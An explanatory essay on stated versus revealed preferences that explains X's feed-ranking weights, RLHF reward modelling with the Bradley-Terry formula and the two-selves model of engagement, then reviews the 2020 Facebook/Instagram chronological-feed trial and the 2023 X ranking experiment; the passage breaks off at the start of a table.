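# Stated and revealed preferences: what chronological-feed and feed-control experiments imply for training AI assistants

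## Stated and revealed preferences, and how feeds and assistants learn from them

Social media companies and developers of AI assistants both build products around guesses about what large numbers of people want, and they base those guesses on measurements of what people do or say. A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X. On most platforms an algorithm selects and orders those posts, usually by how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that generate text, and developers train them partly on human judgements of which replies are better.

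People's behavior can be misleading evidence of what they want, since many people scroll for an hour and later wish they hadn't. Since 2020, researchers have studied this problem in field experiments. Some replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, some ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, and some gave users tools to change the feed themselves. Developers of assistants face a similar choice among measurements when they fine-tune a model, which means adjusting an already capable model to behave as people prefer.

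### Kinds of preference signal

A preference signal is any measurement of what people want that a company uses to train models or rank content. Suppose a viewer signs up for a video app and ticks "cooking" and "science" on a list of interests. This is a stated preference, which is what a person says she wants when asked, whether in a survey, a setting or an instruction. Later she watches a prank clip and taps the thumbs-up. This is an in-the-moment rating, a quick judgement of one item she has just seen. By midnight the app has logged ninety minutes of pranks and four minutes of cooking. From this log the company may infer a revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want based on behaviour such as clicks, time spent or returning the next day.

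The thumbs-up falls between ticking the box and watching the clip. Like the ticked box, it deliberately expresses an opinion, but she gives it in the same mood in which she watched the clip, and it applies only to that clip, not to her evening as a whole. A choice between two replies from an AI assistant is the same kind of signal.

Economists distinguished stated from revealed preferences long before ranked feeds existed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences as emerging from behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by the economist Paul Samuelson from 1948 and by List and Gallet from 2001 to support the point that the two diverge systematically in people.

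The log may reveal wants that the ticked box misses, because people can be bad at putting their wants into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written instructions, though many failed to recognise which method served them better. The comparison between stated and revealed preferences also depends on how they are measured. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people's stated priorities for AI replies matched their ratings on one measure of a reply's qualities but not on another.

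### How a ranked feed scores a post

Engagement is the recorded use of a product, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, and time spent. In a ranked feed, an algorithm selects and orders the posts, usually by predicted engagement. It starts with an inventory, the set of posts that could appear in the feed. It then scores each post and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top.

X, formerly Twitter, has been unusually open about its scoring. It published part of its code in 2023, though *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, called the release highly redacted and incomplete. In August 2026 X also released the parameters that weight each signal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

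The method is a weighted sum. For each post and each viewer, a model trained on the viewer's past behaviour predicts the probability of a long list of actions. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists likes, replies, reposts, profile visits, long viewing and follows among the positive ones, and blocking, muting, reporting and tapping "Not interested" among the negative ones. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

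score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the August weights as roughly 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The August weight for "Not interested" was −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. The table applies these weights to two invented posts, a friend's holiday photo and a provocative political claim.

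| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Claim: probability | Claim: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Score | | | 0.137 | | 0.295 |

The claim scores twice as high as the photo. The viewer is four times as likely to like the photo and three times as likely to dismiss the claim, but the claim draws replies, and replies count ten times as much as likes.

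These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action. People often misread them as exchange rates between actions that have already happened, as if one copied link cancelled out forty likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the August code, points out that rare actions need large weights to affect the score because their probabilities are small. The same post counts about sixty predictions per item, including viewing time at 0.004 points a second. By arithmetic alone, thirty predicted seconds of viewing add as much to the score as a 24% chance of a like.

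In the August code, X adjusted the score after computing the sum. It multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer did not follow the account, and it lowered the score of each further post by the same author. If the political claim had come from an account the viewer did not follow, it would still have outscored the photo, 0.22 to 0.14.

A ranked feed already mixes signals. Most of the terms are predictions of behaviour, but a tap on "Not interested" is an in-the-moment rating, and a heavily weighted one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted with approval that Twitter's 2023 formula also put a high weight on negative feedback. Staff at the company, not users, pick the weights, and they change them often. By December 2026, on Mick's reading, a like had risen to 0.708 and "Not interested" had reached −55.72. A good part of what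 a feed maximises is therefore the company's opinion about how much a reply is worth compared with a like, so "revealed preference" describes it only loosely.

### How an assistant learns from pairs of replies

The standard way to train assistants on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. Finally, the assistant generates many replies, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

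The raw data in the middle step are usually pairs. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. To turn the picks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) sets it out, if the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), then

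P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%. If the rater picks A, training changes the scores only a little, because the model already gave that choice a high probability. If the rater picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's by a larger amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process, repeated over many thousands of pairs, as logistic regression (the standard method for fitting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) on differences between scores.

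The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. A reward model can therefore rank two replies without showing whether either is good, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of usefulness. The data also record only the rater's choice at the time, so they don't show whether the chosen reply turned out a week later to contain bad advice.

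A feed's ranking formula and a reward model both reduce many human reactions to one number, which an optimiser then increases. X's staff set the weight of a reply by hand, whereas a reward model learns its trade-offs, such as how much a warm tone counts against factual accuracy, from raters' choices. A feed predicts the reactions of the person viewing it, but in basic RLHF the choices of a pool of raters shape the responses everyone gets.

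RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert also lists instruction tuning, which teaches the format of a helpful answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. In his account, RLHF mostly governs style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. No automatic check exists for these qualities, so the choice of preference signal matters most for them.

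### The two-selves model

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but still harms them because it reads their behaviour as preference. Advertising pays platforms for attention rather than satisfaction, but the harm in this model arises without that incentive. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl and refills it, which is fine if the bowl held salad, but if it held potato chips, the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

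In the model a user meets a stream of items, one after another, and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one, without any thought of leaving. If the item does not appeal, the reflective self takes over and decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. It knows its own weakness, so it counts the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste. Four quantities govern what happens:

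- Value (v̄) is the average worth of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once its interest runs out, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so carries the user on to the next one.
- The outside option (W) is what the user gives up, per item, by not doing something else.

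A session then falls into two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Afterwards the user would like to go, but stays for as long as item after item hooks the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

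expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away, and session length and welfare are both zero. Otherwise, greater moreishness increases session length but reduces welfare.

Suppose W is 1, and repair tutorials and gossip clips both have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5. The reflective self then wants two videos of either kind and gains 2 from each, or 4 in all. The two kinds differ only in moreishness, which is 0.2 for tutorials and 0.75 for gossip. With a feed of tutorials, the user watches another 0.25 items, for a session of 2.25 items and a welfare of 3.75. With a feed of gossip, the user watches another 3, for a session of 5 items and a welfare of 1. A platform that ranks by engagement will therefore pick gossip, even though the user, on reflection, would pick tutorials.

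Suppose the platform keeps seeking more moreish gossip. Sessions lengthen steadily, up to 6 items when p reaches 0.8. At that point welfare is zero, and if p rises any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to a heavy user who one day deletes the account. In their model, if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

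Moreishness is not always bad, because what hooks people often also makes an item more enjoyable. Suppose the value rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with the span still at 0.5. Welfare now peaks at a moreishness of about 0.29, in sessions of 2.4 items. Engagement peaks at about 0.85, in sessions of 7.7 items, by which point the welfare gain has disappeared. Pursuing engagement therefore also benefits users until moreishness reaches about 0.29.

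The paper's general result is that when the content best for engagement differs from the content best for welfare, the engagement-maximising content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case involves no compulsion. An example is a crisp instructional video (value 5, span 0.5) and a padded series on the same subject (value 2, span 0.8), neither of them moreish. Sessions with the series are longer (5 items against 2) because the job takes longer, but welfare is lower (5 against 8).

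Engagement is a good guide to users' welfare when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues state these conditions and prove a limit on how much welfare users lose when a platform maximises engagement. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible feed would give a session of 5 items and a welfare of 10. Then users' welfare on a platform that maximises engagement is at most about 1.2 lower than it would be with the best feed.

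This is a theoretical model, and the paper does not estimate p or q for any real platform. The model assumes that items are independent and that users do not form habits, although habit may be a large part of overuse. Treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones is also a moral choice. Someone who enjoyed a lazy evening of gossip clips might object to it, and the mathematics cannot resolve that disagreement. Despite these limitations, the model supports a more modest point, that a satisfied user and a stuck one can produce the same log, and this does not depend on the exact numbers.

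### Why a fall in time spent is ambiguous

Nearly every feed experiment reports time spent, which researchers should expect to drop when they switch off engagement ranking. The two-selves model shows why researchers can't tell from the drop alone whether users are better or worse off.

If average session length falls from 5 items to 2.25 after the change, the old feed may have been more compulsive, or the new one may be worse. In the first case, the old feed could be the gossip feed above and the new one could resemble the tutorials. Welfare then rose from 1 to 3.75, and the lost time was time people did not want to spend. But the 5-item sessions could just as well have come from an absorbing documentary series with a value of 3, a span of 0.8 and no moreishness, worth 10 to its viewer. If the new feed buries that series under duller posts and the span drops to 0.56, sessions again average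 2.25 items, but welfare falls from 10 to 4.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other kinds of evidence that could separate moreishness from span. A platform can ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they did; the gap reflects moreishness. It can also survey satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. In the model, beyond a certain length, satisfaction falls as sessions get longer if moreishness exceeds span, and rises if span exceeds moreishness. Finally, the platform can remind users to take a break, which will prompt many of those who are merely stuck to leave, but few of those who are enjoying themselves.

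A platform can also count visits separately from minutes. The reflective self decides to open the app but may not decide to stay on it, so longer sessions among fewer visitors are a bad sign. Both measures count as "revealed preference", but in this model the number of visits is better evidence of welfare than the number of minutes.

The problem remains even when someone other than the platform's owner ranks the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-meaning outsider who re-ranks a feed through a browser plug-in, using only data on users' behaviour, would also have to favour engaging posts.

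### What a feed trial compares, and how to read it

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts that the user follows. It is the natural baseline for a ranked feed, and the best-known comparison of the two took place on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. A chronological feed orders posts by time rather than by predicted engagement or stated preference, so accounts that post more often get more space. Users' wishes still affect which posts are included, because following an account is a deliberate choice, but that choice may be years old. A chronological trial therefore tests what happens without engagement ranking, and a disappointing result is not evidence against asking people what they want. To find out whether people do better with what they say they want, researchers have to rank posts by users' answers or give users a feed control, meaning a slider, button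 or written instruction that changes what the feed shows.

Most of these studies randomly assign people to keep their usual feed or get a different one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, habits and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. Comparing people who chose a chronological feed with people who didn't would not establish this, because the people who chose it may already have been different.

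Some participants don't stay on their assigned feed, because they switch back or open the app on another device. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect. If only half of the people assigned to a new feed use it, an average effect of 0.05 implies an effect of about 0.10 among those who do, provided that the assignment changed nothing for the rest.

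The unit in that sentence is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Researchers use it to put different outcomes on one scale. If people rate their warmth towards a political party from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is one point. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. An effect of 0.2 would be four points and would move the same person to about the 58th.

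The size of an estimated effect has to be read together with its margin of error. With 1,000 people in each group and no further statistical adjustment, the 95% margin of error on a difference is roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way; with 10,000 in each group, it is about 0.03. A small trial that finds "no effect" may therefore have missed one that a large trial would detect. Even a very large trial of this kind changes the feed only for its participants, who still see posts that everyone else on the platform writes for the old algorithm.

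## Facebook and Instagram, 2020: replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

In the autumn of 2020, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of a large group of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). The trial is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested for two claims that commentators have since used it to support: that algorithms don't polarize people, and that people dislike feeds without them.

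### How the trial worked

The trial was part of a partnership between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. The participants were adults in the United States who answered a survey invitation at the top of their feeds in August 2020. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), they agreed to take five surveys, share records of their activity on the platform and let the researchers track their internet use elsewhere. They could withdraw at any time. The researchers randomly assigned them either to keep the usual ranked feed or to see the newest posts first. The change ran from 24 September to 23 December, so it covered the presidential election of 3 November and the dispute over its result.

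The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarization on issues and affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. But they also expected people to know less about the campaign and participate less in politics. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.032 standard deviations on each platform.

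Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### What people saw

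The chronological feed changed the mix of posts considerably. For each kind of content, the table gives its share of the ranked feed, the relative change that the University of Texas at Austin reports, and the implied share of the chronological feed.

| Content | Platform | Ranked feed | Relative change | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
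| Political | Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil | Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil | Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease | – |

The 68.8% rise in untrustworthy posts started from a low base and amounts to about two more posts in every hundred. On Facebook, people also saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%) and slightly less from the opposite side (18.7% instead of 20.7%). Posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences replaced them.

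These figures are shares of the feed, and people spent about a fifth less time on it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which reports a companion trial, found that participants with an unaltered Facebook feed viewed 267 posts on a typical day. If the number of posts viewed also fell by about a fifth, untrustworthy posts rose from about 7 a day to 9, and political posts fell from 36 to 33. The chronological feed may therefore have shown each person slightly fewer political posts, even though they made up a larger share of the feed.

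The ranked feed in this comparison was also unusual. After the election, Meta made temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counted 63 such changes during the trial and objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a separate Meta dataset of links to news, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day. They argued that the temporary changes might therefore explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

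By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for some of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, but not all of it. If the changes cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% from election day to the end of the trial (51 of its 91 days) and had no effect on the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have averaged about 3.0% untrustworthy content without them, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed would then have had 46% more than the ranked feed, rather than 69% more. Even if the changes had applied on all 91 days, the difference without them would still have been 28%.

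That calculation mixes two definitions, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets while Guess and colleagues counted posts from anyone with two or more reports. Bagchi and colleagues also say that their period doesn't exactly match the trial's, and that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

The original authors replied in a published letter. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the ranking changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The researchers had acknowledged in their 2023 paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the control group's feed changed during the trial. They are right, and the problem also applies to research on topics other than misinformation. A platform can change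 how it ranks posts at any time, so a trial of "the algorithm" tests only the settings in use during that trial.

### Why political attitudes did not move

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Self-reported voter turnout did not change either.

News knowledge is a partial exception. The main estimates weight participants so that the sample resembles Facebook's wider US user base, which makes the estimates less precise. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, points to the unweighted estimates, in which the chronological feed lowered news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. He had expected a small drop because people who use Facebook less also see less news there.

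"No significant change" here means no change larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Cunningham (2023) questions whether anyone should have expected a larger effect. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or roughly 0.03 a year, and participants answered the surveys on average about six weeks into the trial. If Facebook's ranking had caused the entire national increase, and removing it reversed that increase at the same speed, six weeks of a chronological feed would have lowered polarization by 0.003 to 0.004 standard deviations, about a tenth of what the trial could detect.

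Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's effect on the whole country could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarization, based on evidence from outside the trial. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, it grew in groups that were rarely online, and other countries with the same platforms do not show a similar rise.

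Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, object to the choice of outcome. (Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, is not the author of the primer.) They argue that people hold fairly stable views on anything they think important, and that changing one source of information for a few weeks rarely shifts those views when every other source stays the same. They cite a larger internal Facebook study in which big changes to ranking had no measurable effect on users' well-being or sense of meaning either. The Facebook researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead.

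The results of two companion trials from the same project, published in *Science* and *Nature*, fit this objection. In the first, researchers removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half as a share of the feed and untrustworthy content by 30.6%, but did not detectably change polarization. News knowledge fell by 0.07 standard deviations in Cunningham's summary, so the surveys could detect a small effect. In the second, which had 23,377 participants, Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a participant's politics, cutting them from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. This had no significant effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes or on time spent on Facebook. People engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that their taste for such posts had not weakened.

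Better survey questions would not fix every problem with these designs, because participants with a chronological feed still read posts their friends had found through ranking. Munger stresses in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the trial because the platforms have changed so much since 2020. Elsewhere, Munger notes that even an experiment of this size could not change the platforms' history or their effects on the people who make content.

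Participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the trial. If ranking influences people mainly by leading them to new accounts and habits, switching it off for three months may not undo much. Later evidence from X shows that switching ranking on and switching it off can have unequal effects. The null result is good evidence that a chronological feed would not quickly calm an individual user's politics, but it is of very little use for judging what a decade of ranking did to politics as a whole.

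### Time on the platform

Participants with the chronological feed used both platforms much less. According to the University of Texas at Austin, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. That is a fall of 21% (1.37/1.73 = 0.79), which matches the figure Eckles reports for Facebook. Iyer's primer gives the fall as 73%, apparently from misreading the ranked-feed figure. People with the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less.

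Some of the lost time went to other apps. Iyer reports that participants with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or 2.19 and 5.63 extra hours over the 91 days. That is about a minute and a half more per day on TikTok and just under four minutes more on YouTube. Both services rank what they show, so people who lost an engagement-ranked feed on one platform partly replaced it with ranked feeds on others.

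Facebook had run similar tests of its own, which became public in 2021 through leaked documents. A 2014 internal report titled "Feed ranking is good" found that users without ranking spent less time in their feeds, posted and interacted less, and logged in less often, according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarises reporting by *The Washington Post*.

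The results of the February 2018 test are harder to interpret. Kantrowitz (2021) obtained Facebook's internal report and described it in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. A Facebook researcher had turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement dropped and people hid 50% more posts, but they spent more time scrolling through the feed, apparently looking for something interesting, and saw more ads as a result. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*, which quotes Kantrowitz at length, pointed out that Facebook therefore earned more money from a feed that seemed to be worse.

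Time spent therefore fell in 2014 and 2020 but rose, at least within the feed, in 2018. People interacted less in all three tests, and in 2018 they also rejected more of what they saw. Under the two-selves model, a session can be long because the posts are worth reading or because they are hard to stop reading. The 2018 test adds a third possible reason, that good posts are hard to find.

The results may differ because the tests measured different things. A person who scrolls further on each visit but visits less often may spend more time per visit and less time overall. The length of the trial may matter too. Eckles had predicted a fall of only 8% in 2020, based partly on a leaked Facebook test, and he suggests that use kept declining over the months. In his explanation, people with a chronological feed logged in less and so posted less, then received fewer likes and comments, which gave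 them less reason to log in. A short test would then pick up the extra scrolling as people searched their feeds but miss the later decline in use. This is a hypothesis that Eckles had not yet checked against use at earlier points in the trial.

### Do people hate chronological feeds?

Techdirt interpreted the 2018 test as showing that people hated the unranked feed. The best evidence for this is the increase in hidden posts. Hiding a post is a deliberate, in-the-moment rating, so it is better evidence of displeasure than a change in time spent. But people who scroll further see more posts and have more chances to hide one. If participants saw 20% more posts, for example, 50% more hiding would mean that they hid any given post only 25% more often. The published accounts don't include the number of posts seen or the baseline rate of hiding.

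In the 2018 test, people saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. The Facebook researcher said ranking normally suppressed such posts heavily because users kept complaining about their quality. Posts from Facebook Groups also rose to the top. When people hid these posts, they were rejecting material many of them had never asked for, and the order of the posts may have had little effect on their decision.

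Iyer and Schroeder likewise argue that Facebook's inventory in the 2020 trial, the pool of posts available to the feed, only works with ranking. It included posts from every group a user had joined and comments by every friend, and a purely chronological feed doesn't limit accounts that post all day. They argue that a chronological feed of friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. Eckles questions how much of the ranking system the researchers had switched off, since an early stage that filters out spam may have stayed on.

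Users' own lists of friends and pages may have been part of the problem. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* describes a leaked note in which an employee suggested that ranking lowers the quality of people's friend lists. That makes sense, because accepting a dull acquaintance has no downside while an algorithm hides their posts. Switching off the algorithm then shows users posts from everyone they carelessly accepted over the years. Someone who knew the chronological feed was permanent might prune the list, but participants in a three-month trial had little reason to.

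Comparing the two platforms gives a rough check on the inventory objection. Munger dates Instagram's shift to a heavily algorithmic feed to the summer of 2021, after the experiment. If a mismatched inventory was the problem, the chronological feed should have done less damage on Instagram. Untrustworthy content did rise less there, by 22% compared with 69% on Facebook. The platforms differ in many other ways, so this is weak support for the objection.

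In late 2021, both houses of Congress were considering bills that would have required platforms to let users switch off automated recommendations. A company that had to comply might well have done what the researchers did and sorted its existing inventory by time. In that respect the trial is a fair test of the policy, and Iyer and Schroeder conclude from it that Facebook's chronological feed was not a reasonable alternative. It is a less fair test in another respect, because the researchers assigned the feed, while the bills would have let people choose it. People who choose a chronological feed may want it for reasons the average participant did not share, such as finding out about a local event before it takes place.

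The trial's evidence about preferences is mostly a record of how participants behaved with a feed they had not chosen. It shows that they used the ranked feed more. The main outcomes in all five surveys concerned politics, and did not include whether people found the chronological feed better or worse, would have kept it, or missed the fifth of their Facebook time that they had lost. The company's own staff had doubts about what heavier use proved. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a presentation from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee asked, "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "Probably" and remarked that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous".

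## X, 2023: turning the ranking algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram trial tested what happens when people who have used a ranked feed for years lose it. An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 also tested what happens when people are given one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the ranked feed on moved people's opinions on current political issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back.

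### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X users could choose between two tabs. "Following" was chronological, while "For you", the default, was a ranked feed that also included posts from accounts the user did not follow. Because users could switch tabs themselves, the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which tab they used. About 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

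The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs, regardless of which they had used before. They paid $2.50 to those who kept to it and came back for a second survey, which 4,965 people completed after an average of seven weeks. About half the people in each starting group had to change feeds, so the trial contains two experiments. It tests switching ranking on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

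The evidence that people stayed on their assigned feed is reasonable but incomplete. In the second survey, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. A smaller group installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds, and 89% of them were on the tab for their assigned feed. The extension is better evidence than memory, but it recorded the setting only when participants ran it on a desktop computer. Undetected switching would most likely have made the estimated effects smaller. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collects reactions from four outside experts, who all consider the work rigorous.

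### What changed and what did not

The table shows how the four groups answered at the end. Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president, and the investigations are the criminal investigations into Donald Trump.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
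| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

On the three political questions, the group that used the chronological feed throughout differed from the other three groups, which resembled one another. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. On this index, switching ranking on made answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25). The researchers had no access to the company's logs, so they measured engagement by what people reported about their use of X.

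Switching ranking off did not significantly change either measure. The estimate for attitudes is precise because the second experiment had three times as many people. The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a leftward shift even a quarter as large as the rightward shift from switching ranking on. By the same rough calculation, the results of the two experiments differ by more than chance would readily explain.

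The asymmetry is much less certain for engagement. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01. Both results are compatible with an effect of about 0.08 in each direction. People may therefore have returned to their old level of use but not to their old opinions.

Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, although other researchers did change affective polarization on X by re-ranking hostile posts. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo and one of the four experts, concludes that the feed shifted particular positions but not political identities. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, Judith Möller, a media researcher in Hamburg, says the study confirms that media content affects how people assess issues but does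 not show that it can fundamentally alter their political attitudes. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Wellbeing did not change significantly either. This matters because the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately left X's default. When the researchers paid them to use the ranked feed, they used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, but they did not report being more satisfied with their lives. The two-selves model would predict this if the extra use came from moreish posts. But it is weak evidence for the model, because life satisfaction depends on many things besides a feed. The implied confidence interval runs from a harm of 0.10 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.04.

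### The registered comparison

The result depends on splitting participants by the feed they started with. Hodler (2023) registered the experiment before it began, under the title *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*. The public text of the plan describes a single comparison between everyone assigned to the ranked feed and everyone assigned to the chronological one, and does not mention the split.

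That single comparison would have shown almost no effect. The ranked feed made attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative among a quarter of the participants and about 0.02 less conservative among the other three quarters, an average shift of about 0.02 in the conservative direction. *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, as saying they had not expected the effects to be "so clearly one-directional".

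The experiment is good evidence that switching on X's ranking in 2023 affected opinions. The main result is fairly strong statistically (P = 0.004). Dividing people by the feed they already used was also an obvious choice, because assigning them to that same feed changes nothing for them. This makes the effect less likely to be a lucky find among the many possible ways to divide the data. But it is still one experiment, and the crucial comparison has only about 600 people on each side.

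### What the ranked feed promoted

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in both of a participant's tabs, so the researchers could compare what the same person would see in each. They used a language model to label more than 268,000 posts from each feed by political leaning and type of account, and checked a sample of the labels against human judgements. The last column adjusts for differences between participants and between the two surveys, so it does not exactly match the gap between the other two.

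| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
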